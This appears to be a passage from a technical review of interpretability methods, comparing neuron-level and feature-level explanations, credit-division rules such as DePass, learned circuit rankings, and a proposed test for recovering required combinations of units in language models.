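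A single neuron can respond to unrelated things. For example, one of the most important neurons for agreement in Llama is strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Learned features can instead be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger sets of features were more fragmented. A general feature can also develop gaps where more specific features take over. For example, a feature for US cities might exclude New York and Los Angeles.

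Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large contributions to the answer "Austin". They then used automatic descriptions of these neurons to pick out 23 that fell into the same six groups as Anthropic's features, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Rescaling a single neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that some neurons have a clear role in reasoning, but the researchers selected the 23 for their meaningful descriptions, so we can infer little from them about how readable the other 234 are.

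### Dividing credit within a layer

Other tests compare rules for passing credit through a model. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split every internal vector into one part per input token and carry the parts forward through the layers. They freeze the attention patterns, the normalisation and the neurons' activations, so the parts always add up to the original vector. At each neuron, they divide the activation with a softmax. If part i contributes cᵢ to the pre-activation, its share is

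exp(cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ)

For the four-input ReLU neuron with inputs 1, 2 and 3 on, this rule gives contributions to the activation of 0.81, 0.49, 0.30 and 0.11. Input 4 gets 0.11 although it is off and contributes nothing to the pre-activation. Every share is positive, so the rule cannot mark an input as inhibitory. If the bias is −2.3 and all four inputs are on, input 4 still gets a small positive share, although it reduces the activation from 2.2 to 0.2.

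Hong and colleagues found that the softmax worked better than two linear rules. They ran Llama-2-7B on factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed when they removed tokens.

| Rule for dividing an activation | Change after removing the top 10% of tokens (higher is better) | Change after keeping only the top 50% (lower is better) |
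|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| Linear, after subtracting the smallest contribution | 64.8% | 87.7% |
| Linear, in proportion to the contributions | 59.4% | 92.3% |

A rule scores well on this test if it puts the most important tokens at the top of the list. The softmax may succeed because it exaggerates differences between large contributions, which helps with ranking even if the shares are wrong. Hong and colleagues themselves describe the softmax as heuristic.

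On Llama-2-13B, removing the tokens DePass ranked highest did more damage than removing those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients or attention, but keeping only the top-ranked tokens worked about equally well for all the methods compared. On Llama-2-7B, DePass also did better than activation times gradient at finding attention heads and neurons whose removal reduced accuracy.

Another test used prompts containing false statements. DePass was used to find the tokens responsible for an internal signal of untruthfulness, and masking these tokens raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on one set of questions from 10% to 43%. An earlier method, which masks the tokens where the signal appears, reached 26%. DePass did better than this method in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and worse in the other two, both with Qwen2 models.

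Another test of a rule is its consistency. One can calculate contributions through a transformer layer's attention and feed-forward parts separately and then combine them, or calculate them for the whole layer at once. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) compared the two results for Integrated Gradients, using BERT-base and 1,700 sentences. For each token leaving a layer, both calculations give every incoming token a share, and the shares add up to 1. They measured the distance between the two sets of shares.

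The best average distance was 0.214, equivalent to moving about 15% of the credit from one token to another. It was obtained with a reference that fills every position with the vector of the token under study. With a reference of zero for the whole layer, the best distance was 0.769. Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because changing the reference also changes what the combined contributions have to match. Within each group, the distance depended on the reference for the attention part, but changing the one for the feed-forward part altered it by only about 0.001.

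The smaller distance also covers less of what the layer does. When every position in the reference holds the token's own vector, the token's contribution to itself is automatically zero in both calculations. Yet much of a layer's output comes from the token's own input, which the residual connection carries straight through. When the researchers estimated this missing contribution for the whole layer, the best distance was 0.784. Combining contributions part by part therefore seems fairly reliable, at least in BERT, for estimating what other tokens contribute to a token, but not for estimating the token's contribution to itself.

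### Learned rankings and very small circuits

If the aim is to score well on faithfulness, one can also train a ranking for that purpose. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each unit a score sᵢ and adjust the scores by gradient descent. At each training step, their method:

1. picks a random number k of units to keep
2. gives each unit a weight σ(sᵢ + c), with c chosen so that the weights add up to k
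3. blends each unit's activation with its value on a partner input, using the weight to decide how much of the original to keep
4. changes the scores so that the model's original behaviour survives better

Because k varies, a single ranking has to work for circuits of every size. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's public leaderboard, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95.

These figures come from the benchmark's other score, the average faithfulness over circuits of all sizes, so they are not comparable with RelP's 0.08. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. At an average of 5.6, the circuits' outputs favor the correct answer far more strongly than the model's do, presumably because the circuits replace the units that work against that answer. This raises the score even though such circuits describe the model poorly. A random ranking gets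 about 0.25 because large circuits contain most of the model.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out these weaknesses and add a score called compactness, which measures how often the circuit still prefers the correct answer, with more weight on small circuits. The learned ranking beat Integrated Gradients on compactness for some kinds of unit and came close for others. A version trained more on small circuits scored higher than the original on compactness but somewhat lower on average faithfulness. The learned ranking and the weaker gradient methods gave mostly similar results for attention heads but different results for feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons.

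Ranking neurons and then editing the list by hand can also produce a very small circuit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied how Pythia-1B continues "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". They used RelP without partner sentences to find promising neurons, added a few found by another method, and dropped three whose removal made little difference. This left 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the subject's grammatical number, the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb, some by opposing the correct form.

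Their scores differ slightly from those above. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when the circuit's activations are set to their average values. Sufficiency is how far the preference shifts towards the other verb when the circuit's activations come from the partner sentence. The circuit scored 78% on necessity and 83% on sufficiency. Intervening on the same head and all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raised the scores only to 83% and 88%. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the small circuit scored 73% and 82%.

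Yao and colleagues also ranked neurons at many stages of training, both in this model and in ten training runs of a smaller one. Such comparisons are much easier without learned features. They do not consider the 18 neurons the complete mechanism, because a second head and neurons at the preposition also carry some information about number. The pruning may also have removed backup components.

### Scoring required combinations

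None of these tests measures whether a method identifies which units must be present together. The four-input neuron, treated as a step unit with inputs 1, 2 and 3 on, is an example of what faithfulness and completeness can miss. Masking an input here means switching it off.

| Inputs in the circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 |
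| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last three circuits all get perfect scores, so we can't tell from the scores that inputs 2 and 3 are alternatives. The circuit with all three inputs would also get a perfect score for a neuron with a bias of −4.0, which needs all three. Input 4 is off throughout the test, so the test doesn't show that it has to be off.

Completeness does expose some alternatives that a circuit leaves out. If a neuron fires when either of two inputs is on, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1 but also a completeness of 1, which is the worst possible completeness score. This doesn't happen in the table because every perfect circuit contains input 1, and the neuron cannot fire without it.

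A ranking is also limited because each circuit it produces contains all the smaller ones. For example, a ranking that begins 1, 2, 3 can produce the circuit {1, 2} but not {1, 3}. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that a complete causal account would require intervening on every subset of the units.

Checking a method against a known mechanism is closer to what we need. Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year, and the transcoder features that Dunefsky and colleagues found fit that account. But the answer depends mainly on one two-digit number, so we can learn little about combinations from this task. The studies of joint effects did test how well methods recover known combinations, but on artificial functions and small networks trained to imitate them.

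A test on a large model would need units whose firing rules are known. Features in an attribution graph would be suitable, because their contributions and cut-offs determine which groups of active inputs are enough to make a feature fire. The algorithm for linear classifiers could list the minimal sufficient sets for a given prompt, or a sample of them if there are too many. Each method would then have to return sets of conditions, including which inhibitory inputs must stay off, instead of a ranking. Its score would count the sets it missed and the unnecessary conditions it added.

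The test should include neurons with the same weights but different biases, since a method that only ranks inputs could give the same answer for all of them. It should also use input combinations the method has not seen, such as only one of two inputs that normally occur together. No exact answer is available for effects on later layers of the original model, but one could predict the results of removing units singly and in pairs, then check the predictions.
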